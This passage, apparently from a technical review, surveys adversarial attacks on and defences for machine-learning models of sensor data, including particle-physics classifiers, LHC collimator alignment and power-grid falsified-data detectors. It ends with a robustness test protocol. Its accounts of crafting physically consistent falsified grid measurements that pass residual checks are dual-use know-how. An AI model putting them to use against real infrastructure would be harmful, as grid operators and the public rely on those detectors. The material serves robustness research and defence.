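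The other defence was a detector, a separate network trained to distinguish altered events from clean ones. After Bechtle and colleagues removed the events it flagged as altered, the fooling ratio on the Higgs task was between 0.05 and 0.08. The detector is less useful than this figure suggests if false alarms are a problem, because on the jet task it accepted only about 80 per cent of clean events at a strict threshold.

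Both results apply to attacks computed on undefended networks. An intruder who knew about the defence could compute a new perturbation against the retrained network, or one that fooled the classifier and the detector together. Bechtle and colleagues had first tried white-box attacks and found it very hard to build networks that withstood them.

The detector's success suggests that most of the altered events broke relations among several features. On the Higgs task, some of these broken relations may have been easy to detect. Physicists calculate 13 of the 30 features from the other 17, but the attack as described changes each feature separately without recalculating the rest. For instance, one feature is the ratio of two particles' momenta, and both momenta are also inputs, so comparing the given ratio with the one calculated from the momenta could reveal an altered event. The jet data contain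 no such calculated features, so the results on that task are better evidence that a network can learn subtler relations.

In the study's only use of recorded data, Bechtle and colleagues gave the jet detector real collisions recorded in 2012 by CMS, a large experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The detector accepted nearly the same share of these as of clean simulated events, although the share varied more from one copy of the detector to another. This supports the estimated false-alarm rate, but not the fooling ratios, which come entirely from simulation.

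Adding altered events to the training data also helped when data were scarce. With 5,000 Higgs training events instead of about 150,000, it raised the AUC on clean events by about one percentage point.

### Recorded signals from a particle accelerator

CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber before they can damage the machine. The crystals work only within a narrow range of angles. Operators find this range by rotating a crystal while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. At the right angle, losses near the crystal fall and those at the absorber rise sharply. A convolutional network helps by classifying windows of the two signals as correctly aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.

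Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested this network on 296 recorded windows, each with up to 630 samples per monitor. The network classified 93.9 per cent of the windows correctly. Like the particle physicists, the researchers were concerned with unlucky noise rather than intruders, and they set their main perturbation budget at a cautious upper limit on the noise in real signals.

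Part of that noise comes from the beam and affects both monitors, while the rest arises separately in each monitor's electronics. Fink and colleagues therefore gave the perturbation two parts. In units of each channel's standard deviation within the window, the change to channel c at time t is

δ(t, c) = ε_shared u(t) + ε_separate v(t, c),

where the attacker chooses every u and v between −1 and 1. With a shared budget of 0.10 and a separate one of 0.02, either channel can change by up to 0.12. But the difference between the two channels can change by only 0.04, compared with 0.24 if an attacker could change each channel freely by 0.12. This matters because correct alignment makes the two signals move in opposite directions.

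The next table gives the share of windows that withstood the attack, before and after Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the network on perturbed windows.

| Shared and separate budgets | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Fine-tuning did not reduce clean accuracy here, unlike adversarial training in the power-quality experiment. The dataset contained only 1,689 labelled windows, so the perturbed copies may have helped simply by adding training data.

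The collimator network withstood much larger perturbations than those on the simulated chemical plant, where a budget of 0.015 reduced accuracy from about 90 to 55 per cent. Training on recorded signals, which contain natural noise, may have helped. But the collimator network also had far fewer classes to distinguish, and its attacker could not change the channels independently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of real noise.

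The study's clearest finding is that a careless attack can give a very misleading estimate of a network's robustness. Before the network receives a window, software subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and fills any unused places with zeros. A standard attack on the network's inputs ignores these steps and can produce inputs that the software would never output. Only 9.5 per cent of windows appeared to withstand this attack. When Fink and colleagues checked the altered windows against the real processing steps and noise limits, the figure rose to 76.7 per cent.

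Tests can also overestimate robustness. When the attack could alter the zeros used as filling, 71.6 per cent of windows appeared to withstand it. After the check, the figure rose to 91.9 per cent, which is far too optimistic because the attack had relied on changes that the real system would discard. An attack that accounted for the filling from the start found many more valid adversarial examples.

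Operators look at a series of overlapping windows, so an isolated error might not mislead them. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for one perturbation of a recorded scan that would fool the network on many consecutive windows. They found one that changed the network's output from "aligned" to "partly aligned" throughout the targeted stretch, and the class probabilities changed smoothly enough to look plausible. Such an error could cause operators to miss the best angle and repeat the scan. This single example shows that persistent errors are possible, but not how common they are.

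### Models that estimate a quantity

A perturbation changes a classifier's answer only if it pushes the input across a decision boundary. A model that estimates a quantity has no such boundary, so almost every perturbation changes its estimate a little, and researchers testing it have to specify how large an error would matter.

Parker measured such errors directly in the network that predicts the voltages and power flows of a simulated 14-bus grid. Besides the earlier search for missed low voltages, Parker looked for the generator settings that made the prediction differ most from the solution of the physical equations. Parker held electricity demand fixed and kept the settings within their normal limits. The largest errors were 0.08 per unit in voltage and 3.7 per unit in reactive power, the part of the power that oscillates between sources and loads and helps support the voltage. Across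 the 87 adversarial inputs from both searches, the mean squared error averaged 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

In the search for missed low voltages, the network was not sensitive enough to changes in the settings. Its predictions were accurate at the original training points, but when the attacker altered the settings, the true voltage fell further than the predicted one. Most theories of adversarial examples are about excessive sensitivity, as when a classifier changes its answer even though the correct answer stays the same. Reducing a network's sensitivity everywhere could make failures like Parker's worse.

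Most of the successful perturbations in that search altered two inputs or fewer, though one needed six changes. The numbers were low partly because Parker measured a perturbation's size as the sum of the absolute changes, and minimising that sum tends to favour a large change to one input over small changes to many. The search could also alter only the generator settings. The result shows that altering a few inputs can be enough, but not that this network is more vulnerable to such changes than to small changes spread over all its inputs.

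Off-manifold directions cannot explain these failures. The inputs to a power-flow calculation are the quantities an engineer must specify to calculate the others, rather than redundant measurements. Any combination for which the equations have a solution is physically possible, so there are no relations between the inputs for an attacker to break. A more likely cause is that the training data contained too few examples of low voltages. The perturbations often pushed generator voltages close to their lower limit of 0.94 per unit, and Parker suggests adding training points with voltages near that limit.

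## Testing robustness when measurements must agree with one another

A perturbation budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows different changes to the measurements depending on whether it applies to each channel, each principal component or each state variable. Researchers have used all three, so two robustness scores may not be comparable even if the stated budgets match. The scores also depend on how researchers split the data and how thoroughly they attack the model, and a careless test can rank the most fragile model as the most robust.

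### What an equal budget allows

Take again two standardised sensors with a correlation of 0.99, whose sum and difference, both divided by √2, have standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.1. Suppose that they measure the same quantity, each with an independent error of 0.1. With a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, an attacker can change each sensor by at most:

| Budget applies to | Both sensors in the same direction | Sensors in opposite directions |
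|---|---|---|
| Each channel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each principal component | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| The state variable | 0.1 | 0 |

A per-channel budget lets the attacker push the two readings apart 14 times as far as a per-component budget does. A model that relies on the difference between the sensors can therefore look fragile under a per-channel budget but robust under the other two budgets.

Limiting the perturbation to each principal component can still allow nearly all the measurements to change at once. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) attacked detectors that used eight principal components of 128 recorded features. When they converted perturbations of up to 0.5 standard deviations per component back to the original features, an average of about 108 of the 128 had changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

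A per-state budget keeps the measurements consistent, but the state they describe may be very unusual. If the voltage angles at two neighbouring buses have a correlation of 0.99, moving one up and the other down by 0.1 standard deviations is physically possible, but the difference between them then changes by 1.4 of its own standard deviations. The power flow on the line between the buses also changes by about 1.4 of its standard deviations.

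### Size relative to the covariance

The Mahalanobis length of a perturbation measures its size relative to the way the channels normally vary together:

M(δ) = √(δᵀC⁻¹δ),

where C is the covariance matrix of clean readings. To calculate it, divide the change along each principal component by that component's standard deviation, then take the square root of the sum of the squares. Raising both sensors by 0.1 gives a length of 0.1. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 1.4, although each channel changes by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.9999, the opposite changes would have a length of 14.

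Using this length as the budget can reverse a ranking of models. If M(δ) is at most ε, an attacker can move the output of a linear model with weights w by at most

ε√(wᵀCw),

which is ε times the output's own standard deviation on clean data. No linear model is then unusually fragile along a low-variance direction. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier had its boundary only 0.15 from each class mean in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.0 for the nearest-centroid classifier. In Mahalanobis distance, the boundaries are 1.23 and 0.72 away, so the accurate classifier is the more robust of the two.

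Neither ranking is wrong. Mahalanobis length measures how unusual a change would look beside normal data, but an intruder who can write arbitrary values into a database isn't limited to changes that look normal. A tester should set the perturbation budget according to what the attacker can physically change, and report the Mahalanobis length beside it. The tester has to estimate the covariance from clean data and set a minimum variance for components that the data barely determine.

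### Instrument error as a budget

Li and colleagues justified their budget by instrument accuracy, but the accuracy limit for a single instrument is a poor guide to how closely several instruments normally agree. The two voltage sensors described at the start each have a random error of 0.05 per cent. Raising one reading by 0.01 per unit, the smallest of these budgets, and lowering the other by the same amount would change the difference between them by 28 times its normal spread. Part of an instrument's permitted error may also be a constant offset, which a model can learn to allow for during training, whereas an attacker can choose a new error for every reading.

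Li and colleagues perturbed only the voltage magnitudes, although their simulated data also included active and reactive power, so the altered voltages may not have agreed with the powers. Fink and colleagues handled this better in their collimator study by setting separate budgets for noise that affected both monitors and noise that arose in each one.

Replacing C with the noise covariance R in the Mahalanobis formula tests whether a perturbation could pass for instrument noise. For the two sensors with a correlation of 0.99, the distance is then 1.4 whether the readings move together or in opposite directions. Noise is therefore equally unlikely to produce either change, but a real change in the shared quantity would also move the readings together.

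Standard deviations are a poor unit for a perturbation budget when the data contain extreme values. Islam and Shihavuddin also used recorded traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline, which had 16 features and included falsified pressures as high as 3.4 × 10³⁸. These values inflated the standard deviation so much that standardisation mapped every ordinary pressure to the same number, and a budget measured in standard deviations would have permitted any realistic pressure. Rescaling the pressure logarithmically and retuning the models raised the macro-F1 of six of the eight detectors by 0.17 to 0.20.

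### Near-copies in the test data

A robustness test is meaningful only if the model has learned something that carries over to new data. The main dataset in Islam and Shihavuddin's benchmark comes from a power-system test rig of Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 128 features include phasor measurements, relay readings and entries from control-panel and network logs. The detector must distinguish cyberattacks, which make up 71 per cent of the 78,368 rows, from natural events.

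The rows come in 15 files, each of which appears to keep about every hundredth row of a longer recording, in order. Neighbouring rows are still almost identical. When Islam and Shihavuddin assigned rows to the training and test sets at random, 46 per cent of test rows had a near-copy in the training set, and LightGBM, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, reached a macro-F1 of 0.905. When they kept whole files out of training, only 5 per cent of test rows had a near-copy, and the same model scored 0.594, compared with 0.50 for guessing in proportion to the class sizes.

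The advantage from near-copies shrank by a factor of e for every 2.5 rows between a test row and the nearest training row. Three newer models for tabular data scored between 0.63 and 0.77 with the random split. On held-out files they scored 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as LightGBM, so their ranking under the random split had mostly reflected how well they exploited near-copies. Holding out blocks of time lowered the best score by only 0.05 on the gas data, and holding out whole days lowered it by 0.01 to 0.03 on simulated grids without near-copies.

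The data can also drift over time. The random forest that Hoque and colleagues tested scored 0.96 when they shuffled its 1,529 half-second windows, and 0.93 when they kept neighbouring windows together. When they always trained on earlier data and tested on later data, it averaged 0.88, and it scored 0.80 on the last quarter of each recording. Drift therefore affected the score more than near-copies among neighbouring windows did. Even these scores may be too high, because each kind of attack came from a separate recording session and the forest may have learned to recognise the sessions.

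An adversarial example is a near-copy of the example it was made from. Li and colleagues used a generative network to expand 2,040 simulated faults to 10,000 examples. For adversarial training, they describe mixing perturbed and clean examples and then splitting the mixture into training and test sets. If such a split puts one version of a simulated fault in the training set and another in the test set, the test partly measures memorization. All versions of a recording or simulation should therefore go in the same set.

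### Attacking the model itself

Islam and Shihavuddin compared six classical and two simulated quantum models under the same attacks. A quantum-kernel classifier looked the most robust under a transferred attack, which was computed on a small neural network. This classifier is a support vector machine, not a neural network, and it compares inputs using a simulated quantum circuit. Its macro-F1 was 0.56 on clean data and 0.52 under the transferred attack, a loss of less than 10 per cent. Under a white-box attack computed on the classifier itself, with changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per component, its macro-F1 fell to 0.01.

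A score of 0.52 was weak evidence of robustness, because guessing scores 0.50 and the transferred attack had removed most of the classifier's small advantage. Always answering "attack" scores about 0.415. A score of 0.01 means the classifier was wrong about nearly every input, which is much worse for an operator than a detector that has obviously stopped working.

Other models also did far worse under attacks designed for them. Logistic regression kept 84 per cent of its clean score under the transferred attack, but 21 per cent under one designed for it. Tree models have no useful gradients for this kind of white-box attack, but an attack using about 600 queries per input lowered the score of one tree model, XGBoost, to 0.09, compared with 0.34 under the transferred attack.

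These detectors were weak, since they used only eight components and most were trained on 2,000 rows. That weakness does not explain their fragility, because a neural network that used all 128 features scored 0.78 on clean data and kept only 12 per cent of that under a white-box attack computed against it. The near-copies do not explain it either. When Islam and Shihavuddin retrained the quantum-kernel classifier without the test files, an attack computed against it still reduced its score to 0.03 or below.

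Details of the attack changed the results too:

- The neural network used for the transferred attacks was badly fitted. It labelled 97 per cent of rows as attacks and scored worse than guessing. Attacks computed on it did 4.6 times as much damage to a trainable quantum circuit as attacks in the reverse direction. After Islam and Shihavuddin corrected the network for the unequal class sizes, the ratio fell to 0.9.
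- A classical kernel classifier kept 24 per cent of its score with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations and 69 per cent with a budget of 0.5. An attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change, so the true worst case cannot improve as the budget grows. Here the larger perturbations made the classifier answer "attack" almost every time, which scores better than being wrong.
- An attack that pushed inputs away from the quantum classifier's stored examples, instead of directly raising its error, never took it below 0.44, even with four times the budget.

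Seven such choices, including the data split, each changed a result on the main dataset. Three of them also mattered on the gas data, though for two of those the difference was within the experimental spread. Two more mattered in part. Islam and Shihavuddin checked four of the seven on simulated grids, and none had its full effect there. A tester can't tell in advance which choice will matter for a new dataset.

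### Comparing attacks with random noise

Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction. On the simulated grids, noise of 0.5 standard deviations per component made most of the models flag every normal row, so a successful attack of that size would not have revealed any special weakness. At 0.1 standard deviations, noise left the accurate models with scores between 0.35 and 0.91, while a query-based attack lowered all of their scores to between 0.28 and 0.33. For the models that scored highest under noise, most of the damage came from the direction of the change.

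Random noise can also show that an attack has failed. HopSkipJump is a query-based attack that uses only a model's answers to search for the smallest change that produces an error. The smallest changes it found for the quantum-kernel classifier were typically 3.4 standard deviations per component, compared with 0.9 or less for the classical models. Yet random noise of 0.5 standard deviations changed 45 per cent of the classifier's answers, more than for any other model. Islam and Shihavuddin looked at 28 inputs on which this noise usually changed the answer. For 22 to 27 of them, HopSkipJump found no error within 0.5 standard deviations, although the noise had already shown that such errors existed.

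With about 18 times as many queries, HopSkipJump was still wrong on 18 to 22 of the 28. It also starts from a random point, and over ten runs its typical distance for this classifier ranged from 0.57 to 4.99. The search may have stopped at a distant part of the decision boundary, because the classifier's output often changes more than once along a straight line. On the gas data, noise did not affect the quantum classifier more than the classical one, so this failure may be rare.

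### What the errors mean for an operator

A single score can hide opposite kinds of failure. Islam and Shihavuddin set each full-feature detector's threshold so that about 1 per cent of normal rows would raise an alarm, then applied the same transferred adversarial attack to all of them. Three detectors then flagged 92 to 94 per cent of normal rows, while a random forest that had caught 66 per cent of attacks caught 1 per cent. At a threshold allowing 5 per cent false alarms, the forest also raised too many alarms for an operator to handle.

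Islam and Shihavuddin also used this benchmark to test defences on the eight-component detectors, with an attack budget of 0.5 standard deviations, and the results were discouraging. Adding one round of adversarial examples to the training data raised the quantum circuit's score under attack by 0.012 and lowered the neural network's by 0.253. Training entirely on attacked examples raised the circuit's score by 0.344, but in eight of ten runs the circuit learned to give almost the same answer for every input, as the neural network did in all ten. Adding random noise to the inputs raised the circuit's score by 0.091, mostly because its score on clean inputs had risen, and left it at 0.11 under attack.

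No defended model clearly beat a detector that labels every input "attack". This is weak evidence against the defences in general, because the undefended detectors were close to guessing. If the evidence that separates two classes is smaller than the attacker's budget, giving every input the same label may be the best that robust training can achieve. Testing the same defences on accurate detectors with a smaller budget would be more informative.

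### Attacks that keep the measurements consistent

To test physically consistent attacks, Islam and Shihavuddin simulated the 14-bus and 118-bus power grids, with 82 and 726 measurements respectively. Half of the 5,760 snapshots of each grid were normal. The other half contained falsified readings that agreed with one another, so a residual test flagged these snapshots no more often than the normal ones. The best detectors distinguished the two halves with a macro-F1 above 0.99.

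At every budget, the residual test flagged all rows that an attack had altered without regard to physics and all rows with random noise added. The test detects even small perturbations because it adds up disagreements across many directions. The 14-bus measurements have 55 off-manifold directions, and without an attack the test's statistic averages 55 with a standard deviation of about 10. A perturbation only as large as typical noise in each direction would raise the average to 110. When the altered measurements still agreed with one another, the test flagged 1.2 per cent of rows on the small grid and none on the large one, the same rates as for unaltered rows.

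Perturbations that kept the measurements consistent with one another still fooled accurate detectors. With a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per state variable, white-box attacks lowered a neural network's score from at least 0.988 to 0.30 on both grids, and the quantum-kernel classifier's score to about 0.25. Random consistent changes of the same size lowered both models' scores to between 0.37 and 0.59. Much of the drop therefore required no knowledge of the model, perhaps because changing each state variable independently produces states that are rare in normal operation.

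The scores do not measure how much falsified data the attacks hid. Islam and Shihavuddin also perturbed normal rows and counted an alarm on such a row as an error, even though the attack had altered it. A detector that flagged every normal row and caught 86 per cent of the falsified ones would also score 0.30.

Hoque and colleagues provide clearer evidence that falsified data can escape detection. On a linear simulation of the 14-bus grid, a physically feasible attack lowered a random forest's macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the forest caught only 26 per cent of the falsified readings under attack. So tree models can also fail when the perturbed measurements agree with one another, if the attacker targets the models directly.

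Consistent attacks transferred less well than unconstrained ones. With a budget of 0.5, the consistent attacks that Islam and Shihavuddin computed on gradient-based models did not transfer to tree models. With a budget of 0.1, they did about a fifth as much damage when transferred as unconstrained attacks did on the small grid, and about a third as much on the large one. The comparison is imperfect because the budget applied to each state variable for consistent attacks but to each measurement for unconstrained ones. A consistent attack computed on one tree model still transferred to other tree models on the 118-bus grid.

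Results on the recorded data were similar. A check on quantities that each relay calculates from its own phasors flagged every row with random noise. It also flagged every attack on the two kernel classifiers that was not constrained to satisfy the relations between these quantities and the phasors. When an attack satisfied the relations at one relay, the check flagged at most 0.8 per cent of rows, yet both classifiers performed worse than chance. Attacks transferred from a gradient-based model harmed the trees no more than noise did. The check covered only relations within a relay, so it provides weaker evidence of physical consistency than the simulated grids do.

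### Implications for the off-manifold explanation

Sensitivity to off-manifold directions cannot be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability in these detectors, because accurate detectors remained vulnerable even when attackers were restricted to measurements that agreed with one another. The models were also sensitive to changes that matched another possible state of the grid.

The experiments provide little evidence about how much off-manifold sensitivity adds to a network's vulnerability. The detectors on the simulated grids take eight principal components as input, and these probably reflect mostly real variation in the state. Discarding the remaining components would have removed most off-manifold changes before they reached the model. A network that takes all 726 measurements as input could have a large additional weakness that these experiments would miss.

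The loss of transfer suggests that the weaknesses gradient-based models and trees share are mainly to inconsistent changes. But attacks did transfer between trees, which shows that models of the same kind share some weaknesses to consistent changes. Comparing both kinds of attack at equal Mahalanobis length, on a network with all its channels, would better distinguish between the explanations.

### Lessons from constrained tabular data

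Researchers who study tables of financial, medical or network data face the same problem, because the columns must follow rules. For example, a web address cannot be shorter than the host name it contains. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe four kinds of constraint: features an attacker cannot change, limits on values, types such as whole numbers, and relations between features. They count an attack as failed if the altered example breaks any of these constraints.

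When adversarial examples must keep the measurements consistent with one another, an attack that is poor at satisfying these constraints makes a model look robust. One network that recognised phishing addresses was 93.6 per cent accurate on clean examples and 93.6 and 91.9 per cent accurate under two older attacks. A new gradient attack that adapted its step size and handled the constraints better reduced the network's accuracy to 10.9 per cent.

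Even the better attack left the accuracy of all five networks unchanged on a botnet-detection task with 360 constraints. Simonetto and colleagues therefore also combined it with a genetic search, which needs no gradients. In *Tabular Bench*, a later benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), the combined attack reduced the accuracy of one of five networks on the botnet task from 96 per cent to zero and that of another from 95 to 41 per cent. So these networks were not robust, even though the constraints had stopped the gradient method from working.

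*Tabular Bench* also compares constrained with unconstrained robustness for more than 200 models on real datasets. Among models with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. After adversarial training with added synthetic data, the two were positively correlated for three of the five network architectures. An unconstrained test therefore cannot replace a constrained one, even for choosing between models.

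Counting impossible inputs as failed attacks can overestimate a model's robustness, as in the phishing example, while counting them as successes can underestimate it, as in the collimator study. Most of the apparent failures in that study disappeared once the researchers applied the real processing steps and noise limits. Discarding impossible inputs is right only if the deployed system rejects them. For sensors, deciding which inputs are impossible also requires a tolerance, because noise makes even genuine measurements disagree slightly.

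### A test protocol

In the steps below, the tester chooses the data and defines the threat before running any attack. Attacks should use simulated or recorded data, not a working installation.

1. Split the data by recording, file or period before fitting anything, including the standardisation. Keep all versions of an example together, count the test rows with a near-copy in the training set, and include a test on later data.
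2. Measure clean performance beside two baselines, guessing in proportion to the class sizes and always giving the commonest answer. If the model barely beats them, improve it before testing its robustness.
3. Define a wrong output. Decide whether the physical state or only its readings have changed, and whether an alarm on a tampered but otherwise normal reading counts as an error.
4. State which channels the attacker controls and at what point in the processing. Give the budget in physical units, then convert it to standard deviations and Mahalanobis length. If the budget represents instrument error, separate shared from independent errors.
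5. Apply random changes at every budget, both independent changes to each channel and changes that keep the measurements consistent. Choose budgets at which these alone do not ruin the model.
6. Attack the model itself with several starting points, objectives and budgets, and keep the worst result at or below each limit. Use queries for models without useful gradients. If random noise finds an error closer than the attack does, the attack has failed.
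7. Add transferred attacks from substitutes that perform well on clean data, including a substitute of the same kind as the target. Treat a high score under transfer as an upper limit on robustness.
8. Pass every altered input through the real processing and the residual test. Report separately how often the attack fools the model, how often the system rejects the input, and how often an accepted input fools the model.
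9. Repeat the test with attacks restricted to consistent measurements, using a simulator if the recorded data do not include enough of the physics. Compare them with unrestricted attacks of equal Mahalanobis length.
10. After adding a defence, recompute every attack against the defended system. Report missed events and false alarms separately at the operator's threshold, with the spread over training runs and held-out periods.

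## Defences that change the model or its inputs

A defender can remove the input directions that an attacker exploits, or train the model to respond less to changes along them. Either approach can also discard information the model needs, so the loss of accuracy depends on how much of the useful information lies in those directions.

### Projection onto high-variance components

The simplest of these defences keeps the k principal components with the most variance and discards the rest, both in training and in use. A change along a discarded component then cannot affect the output. Projection removes large weights on low-variance directions, whether those weights reflect signal or fitted noise, and initial weights left over from before training on directions absent from the data.

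Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed this defence after examining a linear SVM trained on MNIST digits. They reasoned that a component with a small standard deviation needs a proportionally larger weight to influence the output as much as the others. The SVM's weights did tend to fall as the variance rose, and many low-variance components had large weights. The exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it is closely aligned with the difference between the class means. Tanay and Griffin found that low-variance components dominated their digit classifiers only when the classifiers overfitted, so some of the SVM's large weights may have come from fitting noise.

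It may seem pointless to put a linear projection in front of a model whose first layer could learn one. But ordinary training does not reward robustness, and the projection changes what regularisation penalises. Training an SVM normally includes a penalty of ½‖w‖² on its weights w. If an engineer first replaces every input z with Bz, the penalty on the overall weights becomes

½wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

A projection in effect makes the penalty on the discarded components infinite. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer version called anti-whitening, which keeps every component but exaggerates the differences in variance. The penalty on component k is then proportional to wₖ²/vₖᶜ, where wₖ is the component's weight, vₖ is its variance and c sets the strength. For two sensors with a correlation of 0.99, setting c = 1 makes the penalty on a weight on their difference 199 times as large as the penalty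 on an equal weight on their sum. Ordinary whitening instead reduces the penalty on weights in low-variance directions, which fits the extreme fragility that Tanay and Griffin observed after whitening.

The table gives results under white-box attacks with a Euclidean budget. The attack on the neural network searched for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Data and model | Components kept | Clean accuracy | Budget | Attack success |
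|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear SVM | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.5 | 99% → 20% |
| Digits, neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.0 | 65% → 30% |
| Smartphone sensors, linear SVM | 70 of 561 | 96.7% → 94.4% | 0.5 | 77% → 48% |

The last row is the closest to instrument data. Its 561 features came from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope, and the SVM had to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, in people who were not in the training data. The defence helped less here and raised the error rate on clean data more, from 3.3 to 5.6 per cent. To fool the defended SVM on 90 per cent of examples, the attacker needed a budget of 0.93 instead of 0.65. This is an increase by a factor of 1.4, although the paper calls it twofold.

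Attackers who did not know about the defence did much worse. Of the perturbations of length 0.5 that they computed on the undefended digit SVM, 2 per cent fooled the defended one, compared with 20 per cent for the white-box attack.

Anti-whitening worked slightly better than projection on the digit network. It reduced the success rate of a one-step attack with a budget of 1.5 from 72 to 34 per cent, while projection reduced it to 39 per cent. Anti-whitening also lowered clean accuracy less than projection did, leaving it at 97.3 per cent.

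### What later tests of projection found

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports a harsher test of the defence, a strong white-box attack on 26 fully connected digit classifiers that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust network kept 25 components, and fooling it took a perturbation nearly three times as large as the one needed to fool the network that kept all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to fool.

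The same paper also reports an experiment with the architecture held fixed. The digits were projected onto their top components and converted back into images, and a convolutional network trained on these images was no more robust than an undefended one.

A list of grid measurements has no image-like layout, so a convolutional network may have no advantage there, and a threefold gain over a fully connected network might be worth having. But part of the gain could be specific to digits, whose border pixels are almost always blank. The last 74 components of MNIST consist mainly of these pixels and contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the border pixels also explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images vary more along the later components. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and normal images showed no detectable difference.

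### Projection applied to correlated sensors

In the earlier example of two sensors with a correlation of 0.99, projection keeps the sum of the readings and drops their difference. This raises the error on clean readings from about 11 to 24 per cent, but lowers the error under attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 from 34 to 26 per cent. The classifiers with and without projection have equal error at a budget of about 0.07, and projection raises the error under weaker attacks.

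Projection can make a model much less accurate if a fault shows only in a low-variance direction. In the earlier case where the first sensor shifts by 0.2 and the others do not shift, projection raises the error from 24 to 48 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. Projection would also remove most of the evidence that a detector of falsified readings uses.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that reducing the dimension harms image classifiers, which need detailed information, but suits novelty detectors, which have to model only one normal class. This argument is weaker for instruments, where a small disagreement between two sensors may be the only sign of novelty. An engineer who projects a model's input can still send the discarded components to a separate residual test.

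Projection also does not protect against changes along the components it keeps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, attacks limited to high-variance directions were the more damaging kind. On simulated grids, Islam and Shihavuddin attacked detectors that used only eight principal components, and perturbations that kept the measurements consistent still fooled them.

### Penalising the gradient

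Instead of deleting directions, a defender can keep every channel and train the model to have gentler slopes. If g is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input, then for a small perturbation δ

J(z + δ) ≈ J(z) + g · δ.

To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε raises the loss J(z) most when it points along g, the gradient of J with respect to the input z. The loss then becomes approximately J(z) + ε‖g‖. Training on this sum instead of on J(z) alone penalises large gradients. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any channel, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g replaces ‖g‖.

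Ordinary training can leave the model vulnerable because leftover starting weights do not affect the loss on the training data. These weights do contribute to g, so gradient descent on the penalised loss can shrink them. Weight decay also shrinks them, but at a rate that does not depend on how much they affect the output.

The penalty depends only on the loss's slope at each training input. In the inequality by Qin and colleagues, it reduces the linear term but not γ, the error of the linear approximation. A network can therefore have a small penalty and still be vulnerable if the slope changes sharply within the perturbation budget.

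Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, extended the penalty to correlated perturbations. They averaged the loss over random perturbations with mean zero and covariance Σ. The first-order term averages to zero, so they expanded the loss to second order. If J is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, the second-order term has two parts. One of them averages to zero over the data for the best possible classifier, because the class probabilities always add up to 1. The other gives the structured penalty

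½gᵀΣg.

The penalty is ½gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs and Σ is the covariance of the perturbations. If the perturbations are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ² in every channel, it becomes a plain gradient penalty, ½σ²‖g‖². The same term gᵀΣg also limits the damage from a worst-case attack. If the attacker must choose a perturbation δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ at or below ε², the loss increases by at most ε√(gᵀΣg) to first order.

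With correlated sensors, the penalty's effect depends strongly on Σ. For the accurate two-sensor classifier, a penalty with Σ shaped like the data covariance is 67 times smaller than an isotropic one with the same total variance. It would barely reduce the large weight on the difference between the sensors, because the data hardly vary in that direction. To suppress this weight, Σ must describe perturbations that drive the two readings apart.

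Roth and colleagues therefore estimated Σ from attacks rather than from the data. During training, they attacked each batch and updated a running average of the covariance of the perturbations. They also measured this covariance for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using three gradient-based attacks on every test image. The correlation between the changes to two pixels faded within a short distance, much faster than the correlation between the pixels themselves. Two of the attacks, FGSM and a multi-step version of it, produced almost identical patterns.

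They concluded that the network gave too much weight to fine patterns and too little to broad ones. In photographs, fine patterns have less variance than broad ones, so this agrees with Mouton's finding that attacks largely avoid the components with the most variance. A power-grid model with the same fault would rely too much on small differences between neighbouring measurements.

### Tests of the gradient penalties

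The structured penalty did best against random noise with long-range correlations. Roth and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 test image 100 times with noise that had the covariance of the training images, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified all 100 versions correctly. Accuracy was 65.8 per cent with the structured penalty, 57.9 per cent with direct training on correlated noise, 48.7 per cent with the plain penalty and 46.5 per cent without a defence. The structured penalty appears to have used the covariance of the test noise, so the defender knew what kind of noise to expect.

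The extra structure made no difference against optimised attacks. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 gray levels.

| Training method | Clean images | White-box attack | Attack transferred from undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 11.2% | not applicable |
| Plain gradient penalty | 83.3% | 11.2% | 75.0% |
| Structured gradient penalty | 84.2% | 10.0% | 74.3% |
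| Adversarial training | 77.7% | 40.5% | 76.2% |

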